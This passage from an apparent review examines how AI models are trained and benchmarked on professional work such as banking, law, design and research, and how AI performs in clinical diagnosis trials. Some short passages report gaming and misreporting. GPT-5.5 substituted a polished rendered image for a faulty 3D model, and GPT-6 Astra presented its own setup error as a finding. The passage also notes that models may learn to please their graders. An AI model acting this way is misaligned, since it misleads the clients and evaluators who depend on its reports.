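| Long documents (Mehta and colleagues) | Kimi-K2.7 | 1,465 | 100 | 11.0% | 24.5% |

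The banking rows give the share of rubric points the model earned. The other two rows count only tasks on which the model met every criterion, which is a much stricter measure.

The Corecraft model made these gains in a single pass through its training tasks, which is the kind of speed that matters for a short timeline. But its training was not sample-efficient. The model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and those 16,000 attempts let it pass about 17 more of the 150 unseen tasks. An employer would expect a new employee to learn with far less practice. Still, this open model then outperformed Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, on this particular work.

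It is harder to say whether the gains spread to other work. The Corecraft model also improved on tests unrelated to computer parts, rising from 68.7% to 76.1% on simulated customer service for a different retailer and from 18.8% to 25.6% on the Tool Decathlon, whose 108 tasks range from managing servers to grading students' assignments. The model seems to have carried over general working habits. It did the steps of a task in the right order, applied dates and conditions more consistently, and took more steps before answering. A junior lawyer needs those habits too, but also needs to know the law.

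Mehta and colleagues tested the long-document model on 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work from 44 occupations. Training raised its average score from 0.571 of the available points to 0.746. Much of that gain seems to come from fewer zeros rather than broad transfer, since the untrained model scored zero on 54 tasks and the trained one on only 10. Without each model's zeros, the average rises only from about 0.76 to 0.78. This comparison may be a little unfair to the trained model, because the tasks it no longer scored zero on could be harder than the rest. On one leasing task, the untrained model worked out the whole answer but got no points because it never saved the files. The trained model saved the files, read them back and got full marks.

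So most of the gain came from finishing work and handing it in. An employer would value that a great deal, but teaching it doesn't require a leasing expert. Almost all of the rise in the average came in the first of three training rounds. In that round, GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, commented on the model's earlier attempts, and the model learned from those comments through a version of the self-distillation that Dwarkesh Patel described. The final figure also needs some caution, because Mehta and colleagues ran the finished model three times and set aside two of the runs, in which about 40% of the attempts had stopped after a single message.

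The second round, in which the model practised against the experts' rubrics, gives better evidence of transfer. In the four GDPval sectors with no counterpart among the ten training fields, the share of tasks on which the model earned at least 90% of the points rose from 20.0% to 33.7%. In the third round, however, the number of tasks at that level across all sectors fell from 72 to 53.

In finance, *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to analyse European property companies. After 20 training steps, its score on companies it had not seen rose from 67.4% to 82.6%. It gained only 4.3 and 2.5 points on two other sets of unseen material. One of those covered later periods, where the model already scored 93.1% and had little room to improve. Each set had between 25 and 45 items, so gains of a few points could be chance. The experiment shows that a small model can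 quickly learn a narrow specialism, but not how far the learning extends beyond it.

### Answers to copy, or criteria to meet

The medical evidence bears on what form the experts' knowledge should take. Douglas counted worked examples by experts among the best things a developer could have. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, compared several ways of teaching medicine to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained the model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which doctors wrote rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

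The model scored 20.4% when trained to imitate expert answers, and 23.9% when trained through practice, with a grader giving each attempt an overall mark out of ten. Giving the grader a rubric for each question raised the score to 34.8% with the doctors' own rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that another model wrote from reference answers. When that other model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%.

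If that holds for larger models, developers need experts to supply good answers but may not need them to write the criteria. That would make the data much cheaper. The saving might not apply in banking, where Lau and colleagues used AI-drafted criteria only as a starting point and bankers then kept finding faults that coarser rubrics had missed. The comparison also favours training by practice against a rubric, because HealthBench scores answers against rubrics.

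Gunjal and colleagues, in medicine, and Mehta and colleagues, on GDPval, each used the same AI grader for training and testing. Some of the gain in each study may therefore come from the model learning what its grader scores highly. A test in which professionals compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them would be more convincing.

None of these experiments measured whether each new profession takes fewer examples than the one before, which would distinguish Greenblatt's view from Dwarkesh Patel's. They also didn't compare their data with cheaper data. Mehta and colleagues believe that Corecraft's gains spread because of its realism and the quality of its rubrics, but they leave it to future work to test this by training the same model in a cruder simulation.

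### The trade in expertise

The published experiments are small beside what AI companies spend. Mercor, a three-year-old company that supplies them with professionals, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that make AI models, and Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimated in January that Mercor's competitor Surge was taking in close to $1 billion a year. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.)

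The pay can compete with that of professional work. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A year earlier, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working on Project Mercury. They earned $150 an hour for writing prompts and building financial models, much the same work that Handshake's bankers did.

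According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers build the simulated workplace, and professionals on contracts of three months or more design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what should earn a reward. More than 35 companies sell such environments. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Simulating a professional workplace takes more effort because someone has to fill it with believable files. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a public test, investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces.

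The $559 million that model makers paid Mercor in six months would cover roughly 25,000 to 65,000 tasks if each took 57 hours, as in BankerToolBench. A task of that length costs about $8,600 at Project Mercury's rate and about $22,800 at the rate for attorneys. The true number is probably quite different, since Mercor keeps a share, much of the work is in programming, and many tasks are simpler than a merger model. But the experiments described above used between 80 and about 3,500 training tasks, and *RAR^2* (2026), which also covers other fields, set aside 550 finance and law tasks for training. The largest developers have very likely trained on far more professional work than any public experiment has.

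AI developers can collect programming tasks without hiring people to write them. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that turned 450,000 proposed code changes on the website GitHub into 21,336 tasks, each with tests that check whether a solution works. Programmers had already written both the problems and the tests as part of their jobs. Lending, law and medicine have no public archive like that, so developers either pay professionals to invent cases or try to obtain real ones.

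### Why developers can't get the rest

Expense is the only obstacle to getting some of the missing data. At the rates above, 1,000 tasks for one profession would cost between $9 million and $23 million. Even for a specialism with just 500 people, each earning $200,000 a year, that is 9% to 23% of their combined annual pay. Douglas was therefore probably right that the expense is small compared with salaries, as long as about 1,000 tasks is enough. It may not be, because in the Corecraft experiment the model still failed almost two-thirds of the unseen tasks after training on 1,000. Cost matters more when each practice attempt is expensive. A coding model can attempt a problem 64 times for almost nothing, whereas Kourabi and Patel note that one biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

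Trade secrets are a harder barrier, because the owner may lose more by selling them than the buyer offers. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks and other companies fear that sharing what they know with AI developers would help train future competitors. That fear is reasonable, because if a model learned to judge small businesses from one bank's loan files, every rival that used the model would gain the same skill.

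In November 2026 WIRED reported that data brokers were asking companies to sell their internal documents, emails, chat messages and sometimes call transcripts to AI developers. According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), the brokers' messages mentioned one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one raised the possibility of $2 million. These figures are offers, and they don't show how many firms accepted. A fee of that size might persuade a struggling firm with forty employees, but it would be negligible to a large bank. The market may therefore supply plenty of ordinary office correspondence and much less of what the most successful firms know.

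A company may already have given its data away without selling it. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) describes standard clauses in business software contracts that let AI vendors train on customers' financial records, legal documents and source code. A bank can also withhold its files but not its former employees' skill. For BankerToolBench, former bankers from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and other banks recreated jobs they had done there, using public company filings and market data instead of confidential information. Refusing to share files does little to protect a bank in work that uses the same methods everywhere, as most merger modeling does. It protects much more in lending, where the valuable data is the bank's own record of who repaid.

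AI companies also keep their training data secret from each other. Most suppliers of simulated workplaces sell under exclusive contracts, and Anthropic has often been a new supplier's first customer. After Meta absorbed much of Scale AI, several of Meta's rivals stopped buying from Scale so that Meta wouldn't learn what data they wanted. As a result, two companies may each pay for nearly the same 1,000 accounting tasks, and one company's model may handle a profession well while another's handles it poorly.

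The law stops some professionals from selling their clients' data at any price. Data brokers now pay American accounting firms for their records, but The Professions Cloud's *AI Companies Want to Buy Your Firm's Data* (2026) warns that section 7216 of the US tax code bars accountants from selling data from tax returns, even if they anonymise it. Hospitals have more freedom, since federal privacy rules let them share records without consent once they have removed identifying details. Law firms are restricted because legal privilege belongs to the client, so the firm can't waive it in exchange for payment. Removing these barriers would take either a change in the law or the individual consent of a great many clients.

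Developers can partly avoid the problem with invented cases. One question in the training data that Gunjal and colleagues released describes a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The rubric gives points for calculating the full correction of 780 units and for recommending only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky. But such a question teaches the model only what doctors already recommend, whereas a hospital's records would show how patients did on different doses.

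Professionals can write down some of their unrecorded know-how when asked, so it is less of a barrier than it looks. Lau and colleagues had bankers add what they would normally leave unsaid to each request, such as definitions, usual methods and the expected layout, and the models' scores rose significantly. Writing rubrics brought out more of this know-how. Different bankers found different faults in the same spreadsheet, and in a separate comparison many admitted afterwards that they had forgotten to check whether the key figures were live formulas. Capturing what professionals can't put into words would require the kind of observation that Forethought proposes.

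The last barrier is the time it takes to see results. The RTX rubric tests whether a spreadsheet correctly works out the consequences of its assumptions, including a 10% saving in the two companies' combined administrative and selling expenses. It can't test whether the saving would appear, because the merger is only an idea for a pitch. A banker who advised RTX to go ahead would be making that judgement. As a partial remedy for slow biology experiments, Kourabi and Patel suggest rewarding a model for each sensible step instead of waiting for the result. The same approach would work in banking or law, but it would again teach the model what experts approve of.

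Banks' old loan files help, but they usually lack the officers' reasons and any outcomes for refused applicants. A bank could start collecting both now by having its officers explain every decision and by approving a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse. For five-year loans, the full results would arrive at the end of 2031, after every date Douglas and Suleyman have given.

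## Blind comparisons of finished work by AI and professionals

Researchers can ask an expert, rather than an AI grader, which of two finished pieces of work is better, without saying which one came from AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of this kind.

### Which deliverable an expert prefers

OpenAI's researchers started from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector they took the occupations with the largest total wages, leaving out those where less than 60% of the tasks are digital. This gave them 44 occupations in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation based on their own past work, 1,320 in total. A task takes a professional about seven hours.

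*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker must send a quote to a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and produces an Excel file.

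Experts from the same occupation see the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then rank the deliverables. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Because this grading is slow, OpenAI used it on a public set of 220 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts judged every attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so testing one model takes about a year of one expert's working time.

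Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Companies have since released several stronger generations of models, so the best current models would probably score higher.

Disagreement among the experts makes these scores harder to interpret. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. If one deliverable in each pair really is better and experts make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71). A model that did better work than the professional on every task would then score 82% instead of 100%, and a model that did worse on every task would score 18% instead of 0%. Real disagreements are more complicated because many pairs are close and experts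 can call a tie, but they probably still push scores toward the middle.

The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Appearance seems to matter a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly, and Claude Opus 4.1 at formatting and slide layout, yet Claude won overall. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and look at its own pages removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

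An employer would care about black squares too. But an expert might prefer the tidier of two credit memos without noticing that its repayment ratio is wrong, although that is less likely when the expert spends over an hour comparing them.

### Work that a client has already paid for

Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that experienced freelancers had sold to clients on the website Upwork. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Freelancers reported spending 29 hours on a project on average, and clients paid about $600. The organisers chose only projects whose results a judge can look at or listen to, so the index has a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, animation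 and audio, and rather little of what lawyers or accountants do.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the automation rate at 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's rate corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. The index's leaderboard lists 16.1% for Fable 5, which matches 38 of 236, so four unscored projects would explain the difference. Even if Fable 5 had succeeded at all four, its rate would be only 17.5%.

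Each model had up to 24 hours per project, a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when it needed one. A second AI agent criticised each draft, and the first kept revising until the critic approved the draft or the project reached its spending limit. The limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the original emerald cut, plus realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and the work wasn't good enough for a client to accept. Another client wanted a new bathroom design based on a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of the finished room,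 but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

A judge can catch that trick only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do this and set its pass mark so that it accepted roughly 3% of projects by four earlier systems, about the same share as people had. The AI judge then graded projects by two newer models it had not encountered before. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, about 2.9 times the 6.25% that people passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, about 2.3 times the 8.33% that people passed. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a grader like this can show which model is better but not how good either one is.

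The Center's explanation is that judging such work requires operating professional software, the tested models' weakest skill. The AI critic may have made the problem worse, because a model that revises until an AI critic approves the work will tend to remove only the faults an AI can detect.

The finding is a reason to distrust AI graders on models newer than the ones researchers checked them on. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, but OpenAI measured this on 2025 models. The risk is smaller when a grader only has to find a particular fact or figure in a written answer.

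### Finding the right file

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give a model everything it needs and little else, but an employee usually has to find the relevant documents first. APEX-Agents, the set of 480 tasks by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, imitates this search by filling each simulated workplace with duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. In one task, the model must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach is personal data under GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The folders contain the facts of the breach and articles about GDPR, along with another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. An AI grader checks the answer against a rubric of separate facts.

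These tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Brand and Burnham suspect that the test understated what models could do. It gave them 79 special tools, many of which wrap ordinary programming tools that the models can already use. The professionals had also revised the tasks with AI to make them harder, and it is unclear how typical of real work the revised tasks are.

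Models also score low on two newer tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis gives models projects that would take several weeks. The information they need is spread across thousands of Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

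The other is GDPx, with 206 tasks in 11 fields that include law, finance and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in November with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. They criticize GDPval and a similar test, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing occupations by their share of the economy or from a government list. GDPx covers only fields where they expect the strongest models to make the most difference, so its scores are weak evidence about office work in general. Safety filters also block the leading models from some of the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, which lowers their scores.

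### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. Its researcher Anson Ho first tried to get AI to do his job, and it failed every task he gave it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he argued that others should also test AI on their own regular tasks, because the usual benchmarks all have similar limits.

Epoch published a larger version in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Human graders applied Epoch's own standards, according to Epoch AI's profile page for Kelly Hong, the lead researcher.

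*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria for an employee's work. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met every criterion, and it would have rejected or sent back all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them.

Models have passed one task, producing a basic chart. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable one on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work and has dropped the task from the test. The same model still fails a related design task, in which Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style. Fable 5.1 crammed in so much information that the graphic no longer communicated anything well, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. Unlike a basic chart, which mostly has to be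 correct, the graphic also required deciding what to leave out.

GPT-6 Astra failed more seriously on a research task that required it to evaluate other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study. It set each model's token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Pilots are meant to expose mistakes like this, and an experienced researcher would have raised the limit and started again. Astra instead presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

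Suppose the models had solved 60 problems out of 100 and run out of tokens on 22. They would have solved 77% of the problems they had room to answer (60 out of 78), but a reader of Astra's report would conclude that they could solve only 60%. The report could still earn points for working code and clear writing. Hong and colleagues suspect that easier criteria like these partly explain the 65% average. They found that models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples.

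*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

Epoch's test comes closer than the others to measuring what an employer would want to know, but it covers only a few tasks at one research organisation. Epoch also sets the standard for its own work, and that standard may be higher than most employers'. The average leaves out the chart task, so it understates how much of Epoch's work AI can already do.

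### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Work | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Comparisons the AI wins or ties | 74% (February 2026) |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's own research and design work | Criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, with cluttered folders | AI-graded answers against a rubric of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
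| GDPx | 11 specialist fields | Mostly full success in law and finance; varies elsewhere | 19.3% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects of several weeks with scattered sources | Tasks with every criterion met | 3% (Claude Fable 5) |

Some of the spread comes from scoring rules. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will earn 95% of the points on average but meet all 20 criteria on only 36% of tasks (0.95^20). At a 99% chance per criterion, it will meet all 20 on 82% of tasks. A score that requires every criterion can therefore stay low for a long time and then climb quickly. Real mistakes come in clusters, so the gap between average points and fully correct tasks is smaller than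 in this example.

Partial credit has the opposite fault, because it can make unusable work look half finished. The faulty RTX spreadsheet, for example, scored 54 out of 100 on BankerToolBench. Kan and colleagues publish a second GDPx ranking that gives partial credit in law and finance, because so few attempts in those fields succeed completely that full-pass scores hardly distinguish models.

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks apply the same standard, which is whether the AI's work is at least as good as one professional's, so the gap must come mainly from the tasks or the conditions under which the model did them.

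The July results count against project length as an explanation for the low scores. Brand and Burnham gave length as one reason, and the freelance projects did take people about four times as long, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the freelancer had needed, the models did no worse on the long ones. They could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled musician.

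Time limits don't explain the low scores well either. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, models had only an hour per project. The organisers later allowed much longer and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. The budget may matter more, but the Center hasn't yet measured how it affects scores. Even Fable 5's limit of $150 is only a quarter of what the average client paid.

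The most likely remaining reason is the type of file. A GDPval deliverable is usually a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, which a model can write with code. Designing a ring or animating an advertisement often requires a graphical program, and the test computers ran Linux, which doesn't support standard tools such as Photoshop or Fusion 360. Models are getting better at operating software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If models score low on the Remote Labor Index because they operate software poorly, this improvement should raise scores further. For the same reason, a low score on the index is weak evidence that AI can't do a loan officer's or lawyer's paperwork.

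GDPval and APEX-Agents both consist mainly of written and spreadsheet work, so file type can't explain the difference between their results. The clutter in APEX-Agents probably explains part of it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the prompt gave them less context, so the 74% on GDPval is likely to be too optimistic for an office where nobody has gathered the right files and spelled out the request. APEX-Agents was deliberately made hard and its tools are awkward, which tend to make its score too pessimistic.

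Being better than one professional's attempt is also different from being good enough to use. An expert might prefer the AI's credit memo to a loan officer's even though neither is fit for the bank's lending committee. Or a client might have been happy with an AI's floor plan that loses to a freelancer's excellent one. Epoch avoids this problem by asking whether it would use the work as it stands. A loan officer's manager asks the same question, so the 65% average, with no output that Epoch would have accepted unchanged, is especially relevant to forecasts about office jobs.

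### What a high score would show about a job

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness. But they think even a very high score would show only that AI can take over separate tasks, not that it could replace the person who does them. In all three tests, the model gets one fixed prompt and produces one set of results. It has no client to ask for clarification, gets no feedback along the way, and doesn't have to follow a company's wider policies or strategy.

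GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal information, specialised company software or communication with other people. In the bakery example, it could include the credit memo if someone supplied invented accounts, but not visiting the shop, negotiating terms or using the bank's own software. A model that scored 100% on GDPval's lending tasks would therefore still be untested on much of the officer's weekly work.

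It would still greatly change the rest of the week. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model first and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If the task takes seven hours and checking the model's attempt takes one, this saves time on average whenever the model succeeds more than one time in seven, or about 14%. At a success rate of 74%, the expert spends an average of 2.8 hours per task (1 + 0.26 × 7). At 16%, the average is 6.9 hours, so trying the model saves almost no time.

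This calculation assumes that the expert recognises every bad result. Doing so may take more than an hour when a spreadsheet has a plausible final figure and a hidden error. Brand and Burnham therefore expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do with coding agents.

Freelancers are more exposed than employees because they sell finished projects. Hinchcliffe (2026) warns executives in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that AI is now "completing entire remote-work projects unassisted". The best model in July could do this for about one project in six. A client who can get a finished project from a model no longer needs the freelancer, whereas a bank that automates its credit memos still needs a loan officer for the rest of the job.

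Blind comparisons also provide little evidence about the quality of professional decisions. If one memo recommends approving a bakery's loan and an equally thorough one recommends rejecting it, the expert's preference shows only which recommendation they agree with.

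## Experiments on professional judgement in medicine, law and business

To test a decision instead of a memo, researchers need something to check it against besides another expert's opinion. In medicine they often have this, because a biopsy may later reveal what was wrong with a patient, and researchers can follow patients to see who recovered. They have no comparable check on a judge's ruling. They can eventually see whether a business decision succeeded, but luck affects the result as well as skill.

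### Diagnosis on paper and in the clinic

In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases and chose at random which doctors could use GPT-4 alongside ordinary reference material. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small, so the lead of GPT-4 alone over the unassisted doctors could plausibly be from 2 to 30 percentage points.

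A later model, OpenAI's o1, also did better than doctors on real emergency patients. For a study published in *Science* in 2026, researchers picked 76 patients at random and asked o1 and two experienced doctors for second opinions based on the written record. At triage, when hospital staff knew least about the patient, the model identified the problem in 67.1% of cases and the doctors in 55.3% and 50.0%, according to *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

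But o1 worked from notes by staff who had already questioned the patients and decided which answers to record. In ordinary practice, deciding what to ask is much of the work. A 2025 test included this step. Doctors and models received a brief summary of a hard case and had to request every further finding, while a running total tracked the cost of their tests. OpenAI's o3 reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases and spent an average of $7,850 per case. The doctors were right in 20% of cases and spent an average of $2,963, but they had to work without reference books or colleagues, so their score is a poor guide to how doctors normally perform. The model's higher spending shows that some of its accuracy came from ordering more tests. The researchers then built a system around the model that considered costs, which reduced spending by more than half without losing accuracy.

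*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a system Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. AMIE questioned 100 adults by text chat who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, three doctors used the medical records to establish what had been wrong with the 98 patients who attended their appointments. AMIE's top diagnosis was right for 56% of them, and its full list of up to seven diagnoses included the right one for 90%.

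Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They rated the diagnoses about equally good and the plans about equally safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so the study didn't compare AI alone with doctors alone. Some clinicians had no time to read this material, however. The clinicians could also examine the patient, which AMIE couldn't. The answer key also has a weakness, because no test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. For those patients, the study counted AMIE as right if it agreed with a clinician. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

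Andrew Parsons, a doctor who studies how physicians choose treatments, has an explanation for the difference between the diagnoses and the plans. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), he argues that diagnosis largely means matching a patient to a familiar pattern, which suits a language model, whereas deciding what to do next means setting priorities, often while the doctor is still uncertain. For example, two patients with the same heart condition may need different plans if one lives alone and can't afford the usual drug.

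### What AI adds to a doctor's decision

Most clinical trials have compared doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes an analysis by Tretow and colleagues that pooled 42 such studies, from 2020 to June 2026. AI improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with AI does better than about 59% of doctors without it. Results varied a good deal by specialty and model, and most studies took place in simulations.

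*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found a larger gain. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations without AI (65%) and in 105 of 140 with it (75%). After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the researchers estimated the benefit at 12 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 23.

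Doctors with AI have also done better in trials of treatment decisions. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a trial in which doctors with access to a chatbot spent longer on each case and made safer choices. The 92 doctors scored about 6.5 percentage points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE on the records of real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Specialists found clinically significant errors in about 24% of the assessments by general cardiologists working alone, and in about 13% of those by cardiologists using AMIE.

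These gains depend on doctors noticing when the AI is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions, both before and after seeing a model's answer. The researchers didn't warn them that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The doctors' accuracy rose overall, but they also repeated some of the model's mistakes.

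### Penda Health's trial in Kenya

The largest of these trials measured patient outcomes. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and raises a red alert if a decision looks harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), Penda and OpenAI's first study of the tool, covered about 40,000 visits. Officers with the tool made fewer errors, and the paper estimated that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. But these results are based on errors that reviewers found in the records, not on how many patients failed to recover.

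Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this with a randomised trial at 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, 52 officers used AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 worked without it. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and had experts judge whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. AI might have prevented up to 13 failures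 per 1,000 patients or caused one extra. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit within two weeks in these clinics, but not a modest one.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visit records preferred the work of officers with AI. The odds that they considered a recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the odds for a treatment plan were 71% higher. Patients may have done slightly better, but about 98% of those treated without AI avoided treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Two weeks is also too short to see the effects of changes such as better blood pressure control.

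The trial was much too small to measure effects on the most important outcomes, hospital admissions and deaths. There were 27 admissions and six deaths, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events. GPT-4o is also several generations behind the best models of late 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, but better advice would help only if officers acted on it.

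### Emanuel's prediction

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects that human oversight will soon make AI's medical decisions worse. He and three co-authors argued this in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They think AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler put a date on the prediction in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel 2026). Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the *JAMA* essay, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies.

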